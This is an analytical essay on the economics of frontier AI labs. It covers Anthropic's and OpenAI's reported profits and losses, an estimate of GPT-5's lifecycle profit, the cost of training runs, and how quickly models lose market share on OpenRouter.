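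Anthropic's "adjusted" operating margin, which excludes the donation charge and all stock-based pay, was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third. The third-quarter margin means an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, so Anthropic added back roughly $3.1 billion to its reported loss, presumably including about $1.1 billion of stock pay. Excluding the donations is reasonable when judging the models, but stock pay is a real cost and should be counted. On that basis, a margin of about 8 percent seems the fairest summary of the third quarter.

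Anthropic's cash flow was stronger than its profit. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion over the nine months, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Stock pay and donated shares count as expenses but use no cash. Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion of interest on its cash and investments, more than its operating loss for the period, but that interest is a return on investors' money, not income from Claude.

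Some of the revenue may not last. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the total over the nine months, and Sacra notes that large buyers can switch models or spend less. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. That comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so strict enforcement could have more than doubled the operating loss.

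### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104.0 billion, more than three times its revenue. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. Most of these are convertible notes, which are loans that the lender expects to turn into shares.

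Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion through a note that will convert into 1 percent of its shares. When the lab is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth the $1 billion lent. If the lab's value rises to $250 billion, they are worth $2.5 billion. Accounting rules require the lab to record the extra $1.5 billion as a loss because it now owes the investor something more valuable, even though it has paid out nothing.

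Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion at the end of May, which made the shares it had promised much more valuable. The revaluations accounted for $94.3 billion of the net loss, the operating loss for $1.3 billion, and other items below the operating line, net of interest income, for the remaining $8.5 billion. The net loss in the third quarter alone was $23.3 billion, including $21.9 billion of revaluations.

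Investors record gains as the lab's value rises. Amazon, which had put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes, reported a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic stock. The notes had a real cost for Anthropic's other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of a valuable company than if it had taken out an ordinary loan. But the loss on the notes grows when investors become more optimistic about the lab, so it is useless for judging whether the models make money. Once the notes have become ordinary shares, further rises in the company's value will no longer create such charges.

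### Training and inference on one line

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense covers both inference and the chips that train and test future models, and the income statement does not separate the two. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, but the remaining 42 percent is not a gross margin because the expense includes research. If a lab doubled its research computing, the ratio would fall even if every answer it sold was as profitable as before.

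The gross margin in the third quarter therefore depends on an unknown share:

| Share of compute expense spent on inference | Inference cost, billions of dollars | Revenue left after inference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.9 | 42% |
| 75% | 7.4 | 56% |
| 50% | 4.9 | 71% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 85% |

The bottom row is close to the 85 percent margin in Stephanie Palazzolo's article *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, written the week the prospectus was released. That margin can't describe the company as a whole, so it probably measures the share of revenue left after the cost of serving some or all customers. The prospectus may contain a partial breakdown outside the income statement. If the figure applies to all revenue, about three-quarters of Anthropic's computing went to something other than answering customers' requests. That is possible for a lab growing this fast, but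 the figure is weak evidence without a definition.

Strauss and O'Reilly criticise the filing because it omits the number of tokens Anthropic processed for customers, the revenue and cost per token, and the share of contracted capacity in use. US rules require oil and gas companies to publish how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel. Strauss and O'Reilly want the regulator to demand similar figures from AI labs, with a common definition of a token, since labs divide text into tokens differently. These figures would come much closer to showing what it costs to serve a model, but nobody could calculate a lifecycle profit unless labs reported them separately for each model version.

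They also object that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each cloud partner. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company books the partners' share as a sales cost. If the partners kept 20 percent of what customers paid through these marketplaces, their share in the third quarter would have been at least $1.4 billion. None of the margins in the table subtracts this share.

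Comparisons over time will soon become harder. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. These leases are part of about $895 billion of future commitments. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the accounts treat them more like investments in equipment, with the cost spread over time. If the leases qualify as finance leases under US rules, some of the cost will appear as interest, which companies subtract after calculating operating profit. Anthropic's operating margin could then improve even if its models become no more profitable.

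### Do the models pay for their successors?

Even without the split, Anthropic's accounts are better evidence than Amodei's made-up examples. In the earlier notation, a company makes money only if *m* is greater than *g*. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $974 million left after paying for its research, training, inference and staff. The models on sale were earning more than it was spending on their successors. Those models had probably also cost less than their successors, because Anthropic's computing budget had been growing rapidly.

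An accounting choice can't explain that result. Anthropic expensed most of its computing as it received it and had only $482 million in capital spending in the first half of 2026, so it had not moved much development cost into later years.

A single good quarter might still overstate a lab's profitability if demand had grown faster than its bills. Mowshowitz takes a longer view, comparing the roughly $141 billion Anthropic has raised since its founding with the $131 billion it has on hand. The difference suggests the company has used only about $10 billion of investors' money, with revenue and interest covering the rest of its cash spending, including failed experiments and unreleased models. This comes close to the test of adding up every model's lifecycle profit. The comparison is rough, since it ignores stock pay and unpaid bills, and Sacra's estimate of the total raised is lower, at about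 $125 billion. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's models have collectively lost a great deal of money.

Amodei sketched a mature lab that earns $1.50 in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing and makes a profit of a third of revenue. Anthropic has earned more than $1.50 per dollar of computing for two quarters, but its profit has been far below a third of revenue. The sketch counted only computing costs, whereas Anthropic's other operating expenses were 45% of revenue in the third quarter, or 33% without the donation charge.

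### OpenAI's larger losses

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so it spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $1.04 per dollar in the first nine months of 2026, but the comparison favours Anthropic because its figure covers a later period. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue did not cover even its computing costs.

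OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, about $40 billion more than its operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the gap to the same kind of revaluation that produced Anthropic's. OpenAI also depended heavily on its investors. It paid Microsoft close to $17 billion, which was nearly half its costs and more than it received from all its customers. About 9 percent of its revenue came from two investors, with $867 million from the Japanese group SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft.

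Less information is available for 2026. Smalera's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), published by a firm that holds Anthropic shares, repeats a second-hand report that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about minus 122 percent. For the third quarter, The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports revenue of about $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, even with some costs excluded. By each company's own adjusted measure, OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the quarter and Anthropic about $14 billion.

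The revenue gap between the two labs comes partly from accounting, because only Anthropic books sales through partners in full. OpenAI's September run-rate figure of $70 billion also counted partner sales in full, according to Mills's sources, but the later figure of $50 billion did not. If the $20 billion difference was the 80 percent of partner sales that OpenAI does not book, customers were buying its models through partners at a rate of $25 billion a year.

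Applying the same proportion to the third quarter would raise OpenAI's revenue from $10 billion to about $14 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion. OpenAI's loss would stay the same, because the partners' share would also be added to its costs. The labs may define "adjusted" differently, but the definitions would have to differ enormously to explain the gap between OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss and Anthropic's $2.5 billion profit.

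OpenAI's loss doesn't by itself show whether its models earn back what they cost, but Anthropic's profitable quarter would be unlikely if its models lost money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's is growing about threefold a year.

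### Zhipu, MiniMax and Alphabet

Two Chinese labs, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, before Anthropic sold shares in New York. Their prospectuses separate the cost of sales from research and development, so both report a gross margin.

Zhipu's prospectus gives revenue of about 191 million yuan for the first half of 2025, a gross margin of 50 percent and research spending of about 1.6 billion yuan. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of that year, a gross margin of 23 percent and research spending of $180 million. Gross profit covered about 6 percent of research spending at Zhipu and 7 percent at MiniMax. Most of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, so its 50 percent margin is weak evidence of the margin on selling tokens. Its cloud service earned almost no gross profit.

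The MiniMax and Zhipu figures predate their listings and come from labs much smaller than Anthropic. Young companies can grow out of such ratios, and Anthropic's own revenue was less than its computing bill throughout 2025. But the figures show that a lab can have a positive gross margin and still earn far too little to pay for its research.

Alphabet's detailed, audited annual accounts are even less useful for judging a model's economics. Alphabet reports results for Google's consumer services, its cloud business and a group of smaller ventures. It puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a separate central category, along with other shared expenses. Income from Gemini is spread across search advertising, subscriptions and cloud sales, and Alphabet does not report a total.

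Alphabet also profits from a rival's models. Google owns part of Anthropic and has a hosting contract with it worth at least $121.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google included Anthropic's commitment in a total for future cloud sales without naming the customer. Growth in Google's cloud business may therefore come from Claude's success as well as Gemini's, and readers can't tell from Alphabet's accounts how much comes from each.

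## Outside estimates of what one model cost and earned

Company accounts don't show the lifecycle profit of a single model, so analysts estimate it from reported totals, leaks and assumptions. The most detailed attempt so far is a study of GPT-5 that Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published in January 2026 with the newsletter Exponential View. In March they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered that of marketing costs, and the figures below include those changes. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company reviewed the study.

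### GPT-5's revenue and costs

OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so Sevilla and colleagues counted revenue from everything it sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. This included subscriptions, API use and older models such as GPT-4o. They ended the period when GPT-5.2 came out because that model seemed to come from a new pre-training run.

OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December. If revenue grew steadily between those points, it averaged nearly $1.5 billion a month, or $6.1 billion for the period.

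They estimated inference cost from the $8.8 billion that OpenAI appeared to have spent on inference over the full year, assuming that this spending rose in step with revenue. OpenAI earned 47 percent of the year's revenue during GPT-5's period, so they assigned the same share of the inference cost to GPT-5, about $4.1 billion, and added $0.2 billion for servers and networking. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30 percent. They repeated the calculation with many combinations of plausible inputs and got a 90 percent interval of 25 to 45 percent for the margin.

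The other running costs are less certain. Visa filings suggested an average salary of $310,000, to which the estimate adds 40 percent for benefits. It assumes that 40 percent of about 3,500 employees worked on running models, which gives $0.2 billion of pay for the period. The same share of stock awards adds $1 billion. Marketing adds $0.5 billion, based on a reported 2024 figure scaled up in line with revenue, and offices, lawyers and administration add $0.2 billion. Together these costs use up the whole gross profit, so the estimated operating margin before development cost is minus 5 percent, with an interval from minus 30 to plus 10 percent.

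They put OpenAI's research spending for 2025 at about $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for computing, $4.6 billion for staff and $1 billion for data. To estimate GPT-5's share, they assumed that work on the model began only after OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April. They counted all research spending from that date until GPT-5's launch, which came to about $5 billion. By this count, GPT-5 earned back about two-fifths of its development cost before GPT-5.2 replaced it.

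### How the estimate compares with the audited figures

Readers can check most of these inputs against the audited totals in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026).

OpenAI's reported revenue supports the estimate. The company took in $13.07 billion over the year, and *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, puts the first half at about $4.3 billion. That leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half. GPT-5's period covered 127 of those 184 days, so its proportional share is $6.1 billion.

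Inference costs are harder to check. OpenAI's audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which implies a gross margin of 43 percent, near the top of the study's interval. But OpenAI may have counted some computing for free users as sales and marketing, as Sevilla and colleagues suspected. Sales and marketing expenses rose from $1.1 billion in 2024 to $5.7 billion in 2025, which seems too much for advertising and sales staff alone. Only $0.5 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing, so if the total includes a lot of computing for free users, most of that computing must have run on other companies' chips.

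Adding together all costs other than research makes their classification irrelevant. These costs came to $14.8 billion, which gives an operating margin of minus 13 percent before development cost. That is worse than the study's central estimate but well inside its interval. The audited costs may include Microsoft's share of revenue, which the study left out. If that share was 20 percent, removing it would raise the margin to about plus 7 percent.

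The study's estimate of research spending was the furthest off. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research, about $4 billion more than the study assumed. However, the study also seems to have assigned too much of the year's total to GPT-5. It assumed that spending was growing 2.3-fold a year and put 35 percent of the total between 16 April and 7 August. Growth at that rate would put about 29 percent there, because most of the period falls in the first half of the year, when spending was lower. The two errors largely cancel, since 29 percent of $19.2 billion is about $5.5 billion, close to 35 percent of the study's lower total.

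### What would have made GPT-5 pay

The result depends much more on how long the model was on sale, and on which research costs are counted against it, than on the gross margin. To recover $5 billion from $6.1 billion of revenue, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of 82 percent, higher than most software companies achieve. It could also have recovered the money by keeping GPT-5 on sale for ten months instead of four at the same monthly profit. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the short sales period to competition, noting that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

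| Billions of dollars | Gross profit | Development cost | Lifecycle profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 2.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Gross margin of 45 percent | 2.7 | 5.0 | −2.3 |
| Six more months on sale | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 included, to early March 2026 | 4.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Research pays off after a year | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Sevilla and colleagues tried counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same family. It earned about $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months as the default model, which doubled the family's total to $4 billion. But they thought it had taken at least two more months of research, at $1 billion or more a month, which raised the development cost to over $7 billion. They suggested that the family might break even after three more months on sale. At OpenAI's February gross profit of roughly $0.7 billion, it would take a little over four months.

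Spreading research costs over later models helps only a little once GPT-5's costs also include a share of earlier research. If OpenAI spent $5 billion on research in one four-month period and spending was growing 2.3-fold a year, it spent about $3.8 billion in the previous four months. Even if each period's research benefited only the next model, GPT-5's research cost would fall only from $5 billion to $3.8 billion, still nearly twice its gross profit.

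The gap closes only if research takes much longer to pay off. With an average delay of a year, GPT-5 would bear about $2.2 billion in research spending and roughly break even. A delay that long is plausible, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models eleven months before GPT-5 and probably used what it had learned from them, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure the actual delay.

The study has two other biases that work in opposite directions. It overstates GPT-5's revenue by including sales of older models, and it overstates the development cost by including all of OpenAI's research over those months, some of which had nothing to do with GPT-5.

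### Two objections to the estimate

Defenders of the labs reply that models are already profitable in the sense that matters, because customers pay more for answers than the answers cost to produce, and labs can cut research spending later. Sevilla and colleagues are sympathetic to this argument and point out that Uber accumulated a $32.5 billion deficit before its first profitable year.

The gross margin supports this reply, but the audited accounts show its limits. Even with no research spending in 2025, and everything else unchanged, OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion. It could have reduced that loss by cutting marketing or restricting free use, but that might have slowed its growth.

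A stronger version of the reply is that margins have risen since GPT-5. The economist Brad DeLong reports an estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent within a year. He cites it while reconstructing the reasoning behind the forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). At a 70 percent margin, OpenAI would have earned $4.3 billion during GPT-5's four months and needed less than one more month to repay $5 billion. GPT-5 is therefore a weak guide to what a lab with much better margins earns from a model in 2026. But labs also have more to recover on newer models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

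In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* (September 2025), Zitron argued that even the reported figures understate the cost of running models, because OpenAI pays a discounted rate for its computing and reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer. He also argued that executives call inference profitable only by leaving out most other costs. OpenAI's internal "compute margin" does exclude many costs. Fortune (2025) describes it as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, so it omits the cost of serving free users.

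If OpenAI paid 20 percent less than the normal price for inference during GPT-5's period, the same inference would have cost $5.4 billion at full price, reducing gross profit to $0.7 billion. If the discount was 30 percent, paying full price would have left no gross profit. Analytics Drift notes that SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June 2026, which raises the same concern about Anthropic's first profitable quarter. The reduction may partly reflect capacity that SpaceX was still installing, in which case less of it was a true discount.

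Zitron's record is mixed. He expected OpenAI to spend at least $15 billion on computing in 2025, and possibly over $20 billion, which fits the $17.2 billion it paid Microsoft. But he cited a gross margin of 10 percent for 2024, whereas the audited accounts imply 28 percent. He also saw no way for OpenAI, Anthropic or any company building on their models to make a profit without huge price increases, but less than a year later Anthropic made an operating profit after covering its research costs.

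### What a training run costs

GPT-5's final training run was a small part of the $5 billion, but outsiders can estimate the cost of such a run more directly than the cost of a lab's other research.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) treated a chip as an asset that loses value when better ones appear. They estimated the loss at about 28 percent a year, based on past improvements in chips. They counted the value that chips lost during a training run, plus electricity, as the cost of using them. Under this method, a chip worth $30,000 at the start of a run, including its share of the server and network, costs about $1.10 an hour before electricity. Multiplying this rate by the run's chip-hours gives its hardware cost.

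By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train. The hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy, but most of its value remained after the run. Cottier and colleagues also multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices and got costs about twice as high on average. They preferred the first method for large labs, which usually own their chips or rent them at privately negotiated prices.

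Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the final training run for 41 frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If this continued, the most expensive run would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027. For four models, they also estimated the cost of experiments and staff. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total, and energy for only 2 to 6 percent.

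A more recent estimate covers Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which comes to $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. The method based on depreciation and electricity gave the same figure. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI considered. Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate very reliable.

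Grok 4 came out a little over two years after GPT-4 and cost about twelve times as much to train. That implies costs grew nearly threefold a year, faster than Cottier and colleagues found. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Yet in July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Labs may well have done larger runs in secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable models disclose the least about them, so cost estimates are becoming less reliable for the models that matter most to this question.

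### Where the rest of the computing went

The estimate that final runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 depends on two uncertain numbers.

The larger of the two is OpenAI's total research computing. Press reports based on documents shown to investors gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research computing, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted the $1 billion as $2 billion of actual spending, for a total of $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total is $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs falls to 8 percent. If OpenAI spent only the $4 billion reported, the share rises to 12 percent. The audited accounts show $7.8 billion for all research and development in 2024, which leaves a plausible amount for staff and data in each case.

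The final runs cost about $0.5 billion, most of it probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained that model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, the low values give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure would be less than a third of what OpenAI spent on research computing.

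For the comparison with smaller labs, Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, because a lab pays for a model before releasing it. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, close to OpenAI's and Z.ai's. The 12 percent figure is a lower bound because they could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total.

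Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run. The later figures suggest about ten times for OpenAI. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, since a lab's total also covers research for future models and for models it never releases. Even so, multiplying the cost of a training run by two or three probably still gives far too low an estimate of the model's full development cost.

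Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If the run also cost less than $390 million, GPT-5 earned back that cost in under a month. Over its whole life, however, GPT-5 fell about $3 billion short of its development cost. An executive could therefore truthfully say that a model had paid for its training even though the model lost money.

The gap also affects how long a leading model can keep its customers. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes to finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can build a similar model for much less. They expected labs behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, and their data showed this for MiniMax but not for Z.ai, which leaves the question open.

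### A forecast and the filed result

Nobody can check the GPT-5 estimate directly, because OpenAI has never published a model's revenue or cost. Forecasts of company totals are easier to test. In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025) predicted that OpenAI's cloud computing bill for the year would exceed $15 billion. The audited $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft fits that prediction, although it may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as computing.

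SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI computing, made a more difficult prediction. It builds up a lab's results from estimates for each product, price tier and type of customer. On 8 July 2026, Brookhart and colleagues used that method to forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Whether they were right depends on what counts as profit:

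| Measure of Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit | Billions of dollars | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| As filed | −0.6 | No |
| Excluding stock pay only | about 0.5 | No |
| Excluding the charge for donated shares only | about 1.4 | Yes |
| Excluding both ("adjusted") | about 2.5 | Yes |

The adjusted figure is probably the fairest comparison, because Brookhart and colleagues cited figures in *The Wall Street Journal* as confirmation of their method, and the profit projections then in the press left out stock pay. They could hardly have foreseen the $2 billion charge for donated shares. Measured against the adjusted figure, the forecast was correct and cautious. DeLong's reconstruction assumed a 10 percent operating margin on revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion, which gives a profit of $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15 percent on revenue of $17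 billion, according to Sacra.

"More than $1 billion" is a low bar for a company growing this fast, so the success is only modest evidence that the method works. Anthropic's own profit projection for the previous quarter was much further off. AESOP Academy (2026) reports that investor materials from May projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, excluding stock pay. Less than six weeks of the quarter remained when those materials reached the press. Revenue came in only 6 percent higher than projected, but adjusted profit was about $2.2 billion, four times the projection. Profit is the difference between revenue and costs, which are both much larger, so a small percentage error in either can change profit several times over.

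## How fast models lose customers: evidence from a marketplace

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months and would have needed roughly ten to repay its development cost. One example isn't enough to tell whether four months is typical. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly 176 model versions lost their share of sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every lab. Economic depreciation is the rate at which an asset's earning power falls with age, which can differ from the depreciation recorded in a company's accounts. A model's weights don't wear out, so a version released in 2024 can answer a question today just as it did then. If it earns less, that is usually because customers can buy something better.

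### The marketplace data

OpenRouter gives developers a single connection to hundreds of models, so they can switch models, even between labs, just by changing the model's name. They pay the lab's list price plus a small fee.

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly history from 437 copies of its pages in the Internet Archive and used OpenRouter's official data feed for the last 22 weeks. Their records cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Weekly use grew over that period from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion.

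Each version's revenue is calculated as its tokens multiplied by its list prices, and its share is that revenue divided by the revenue of all paid versions. Revenue is concentrated in a few models, with the ten largest versions earning 88 percent of it in the median week.

They also needed to compare the capability of models released more than two years apart. This is difficult because old benchmarks become too easy for newer models, and Artificial Analysis, the independent company whose test results they used, has rescaled its overall index several times. They used an item-response model, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, using models that took both old and new tests to link the two. On the resulting scale, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is at zero, and one unit is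 one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, across the models on sale. The capability of the best model available rose by 1.03 units a year.

An index that Epoch AI built from different benchmarks ranks the models almost identically, so the choice of tests probably matters little.

### Half the share in twelve weeks

Zhang and colleagues call a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth of available versions by capability when it entered. They measured decline from a version's fourth week because developers take a few weeks to connect a new version to their products. From that point, the median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks, three-quarters within twenty weeks, and about 96 percent within a year. Weaker versions declined almost as fast.

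These declines are in log points, a unit of proportional change. A fall of 1 log point leaves about 37 percent of the starting value, and a fall of 2 leaves about 14 percent. The central estimate for a frontier version is a fall of 3.2 log points a year (96 percent), with a range of 2.4 to 3.6 (91 to 97 percent). The low end comes from the 28 frontier versions that were still selling a year after entry. Versions that left the market sooner fell faster.

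Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o's share fell more gradually, from a peak of 18 percent to under 1 percent a year after launch.

A model version can lose market share without losing much revenue if the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that kept a twelfth of its initial share would earn as much as it did after launch. The median surviving version earned only 8 percent less at the end of the year than after its launch, so its share fell mostly because it missed out on the market's growth.

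That result depends on very fast growth, and OpenRouter grew faster than the labs themselves. Zhang and colleagues also calculated what would happen to a version's revenue if its market grew only as fast as a large lab's total sales:

| Growth of the market in a year | Change in a frontier version's revenue |
|---|---|
| About twelvefold (OpenRouter) | −8% |
| About 4.5-fold (Anthropic's total revenue) | −67% |
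| About threefold (OpenAI's total revenue) | −78% |
| None | More than −90% |

Even on OpenRouter, the fall was 39 percent when "frontier" was defined more strictly, by comparing each version only with others entering in the same week. Zhang and colleagues base depreciation on market share because market growth raises the earnings of old and new versions alike. National statisticians treat such a gain as a change in the asset's price, separate from ageing. But a lab has to recover its development cost from revenue, so a slowdown in the market would hurt it even if its models kept losing share at the same rate.

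Older models appear to have lost share mostly because applications replaced them, not because the applications built on them were dying out. In records from 277 applications, Zhang and colleagues found that older versions lost share inside those applications almost as fast as on the whole platform. The applications that relied on older versions also grew slightly faster than the rest. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on OpenRouter.

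### Who takes the lost share

Labs release models too often for a simple before-and-after comparison. Zhang and colleagues followed four flagship models. While each was on sale, rivals released between 48 and 74 models of similar or greater capability. A flagship's share fell by 23 percent on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by 21 percent in the rare four-week periods without one. Release timing is therefore almost no help in identifying which releases caused the losses.

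They instead used a model of demand to work out where each version's lost share went. In this model, each version has an appeal that rises with its capability and falls with its price. Its share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer, so if nothing about the version changes, its share can fall only because the total has grown.

Nobody can observe that total directly, so Zhang and colleagues inferred it from an anchor group of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and whose list prices had not changed. They assumed that the appeal of these versions was constant. If the anchor group's share of all tokens fell from 10 percent last week to 9.5 percent this week, the total must have grown by about 5 percent, and any other unchanged version should also have lost about 5 percent of its share. The gains of the other models then show where the growth came from.

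Their basic version of the calculation assumes that a new model draws customers from every other model in proportion to its size. An alternative version allows a lab's own models to compete more closely with each other:

| Share of the first-year decline due to | Basic calculation | Closer competition within a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Newer versions from rivals | 84% | 79% |
| Newer versions from the same lab | 14% | 36% |
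| Free, small and untested models | 6% | 5% |
| Everything else | −4% | −20% |

The negative figures mean that other changes, mainly in a version's own appeal, slowed the version's decline. Price cuts on older versions had almost no effect, because labs rarely change the price of a model already on sale. They compete by releasing new versions that offer more for the money.

The assumption about the anchor group is the weakest part of the calculation. Old models can become less attractive for reasons unrelated to rivals, for instance if a lab slows them down or announces a shutdown date, and the calculation then attributes too much of the decline to rivals. Excluding such models from the anchor group reduced the rivals' share only to 81 percent, and any minimum age between 12 and 45 weeks gave a figure from 76 to 90 percent. But with a minimum age of a year, the rivals' share fell to 53 percent,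 and nearly half of the decline appeared to come from the version itself becoming less attractive. Few models were that old in the early part of the data, so this last result deserves less weight. The basic estimate also rests on only 28 versions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 63 to 112 percent.

Other research on the same marketplace seems to contradict the finding about rivals. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked the use of leading models for twenty days before and after several major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals' models barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet displaced Claude 3.7 in much the same way. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a lot of use without a visible fall in the use of other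 models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* draws on this work to conclude that demand for new models rarely comes from other labs' users.

Both findings can be true because one is about shares and the other is about the number of tokens. Suppose an old model handles 100 out of 1,000 tokens, and a rival's new model then attracts 1,000 tokens of new demand. The old model's share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, even though none of its customers has left. The lost share would count as taken by the rival under Zhang and colleagues' method.

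The better reading of their result is therefore that rivals win most of the new business an old version would need to keep its share, not that four out of five departing customers go to another lab. Customers who leave an old Claude model seem likely to choose a newer one. For the same reason, the higher estimate for a lab's own successors, about a third, is more believable than the lower one. The basic calculation rules out the especially close competition between Claude models that Demirer and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside applications, and their estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to settle the question.

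A lab can thus keep a strong position even though each of its models loses customers over time. Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks by releasing new models.

### A formula for the decline

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang) argues from theory that one lab's progress reduces the value of its rivals' existing models. The later study measures that effect with two quantities.

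Zhang and colleagues estimated two quantities. The first is θ, the sensitivity of demand to capability. They compared versions on sale in the same week, adjusting for the developer, price, speed and other features, and got 2.74. At that value, a version one unit more capable than another had about fifteen times the other's share. The second is *g*, the yearly growth in rivals' capability, which they put at 1.03 units.

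Consider a version with share *s* whose weights and price stay fixed. Each rival's appeal grows at the rate θ*g*. Rivals make up 1 − *s* of the total appeal, so the total grows at θ*g*(1 − *s*), and the version's share falls at the same rate:

decay = θ × (1 − *s*) × *g* = 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78 log points a year

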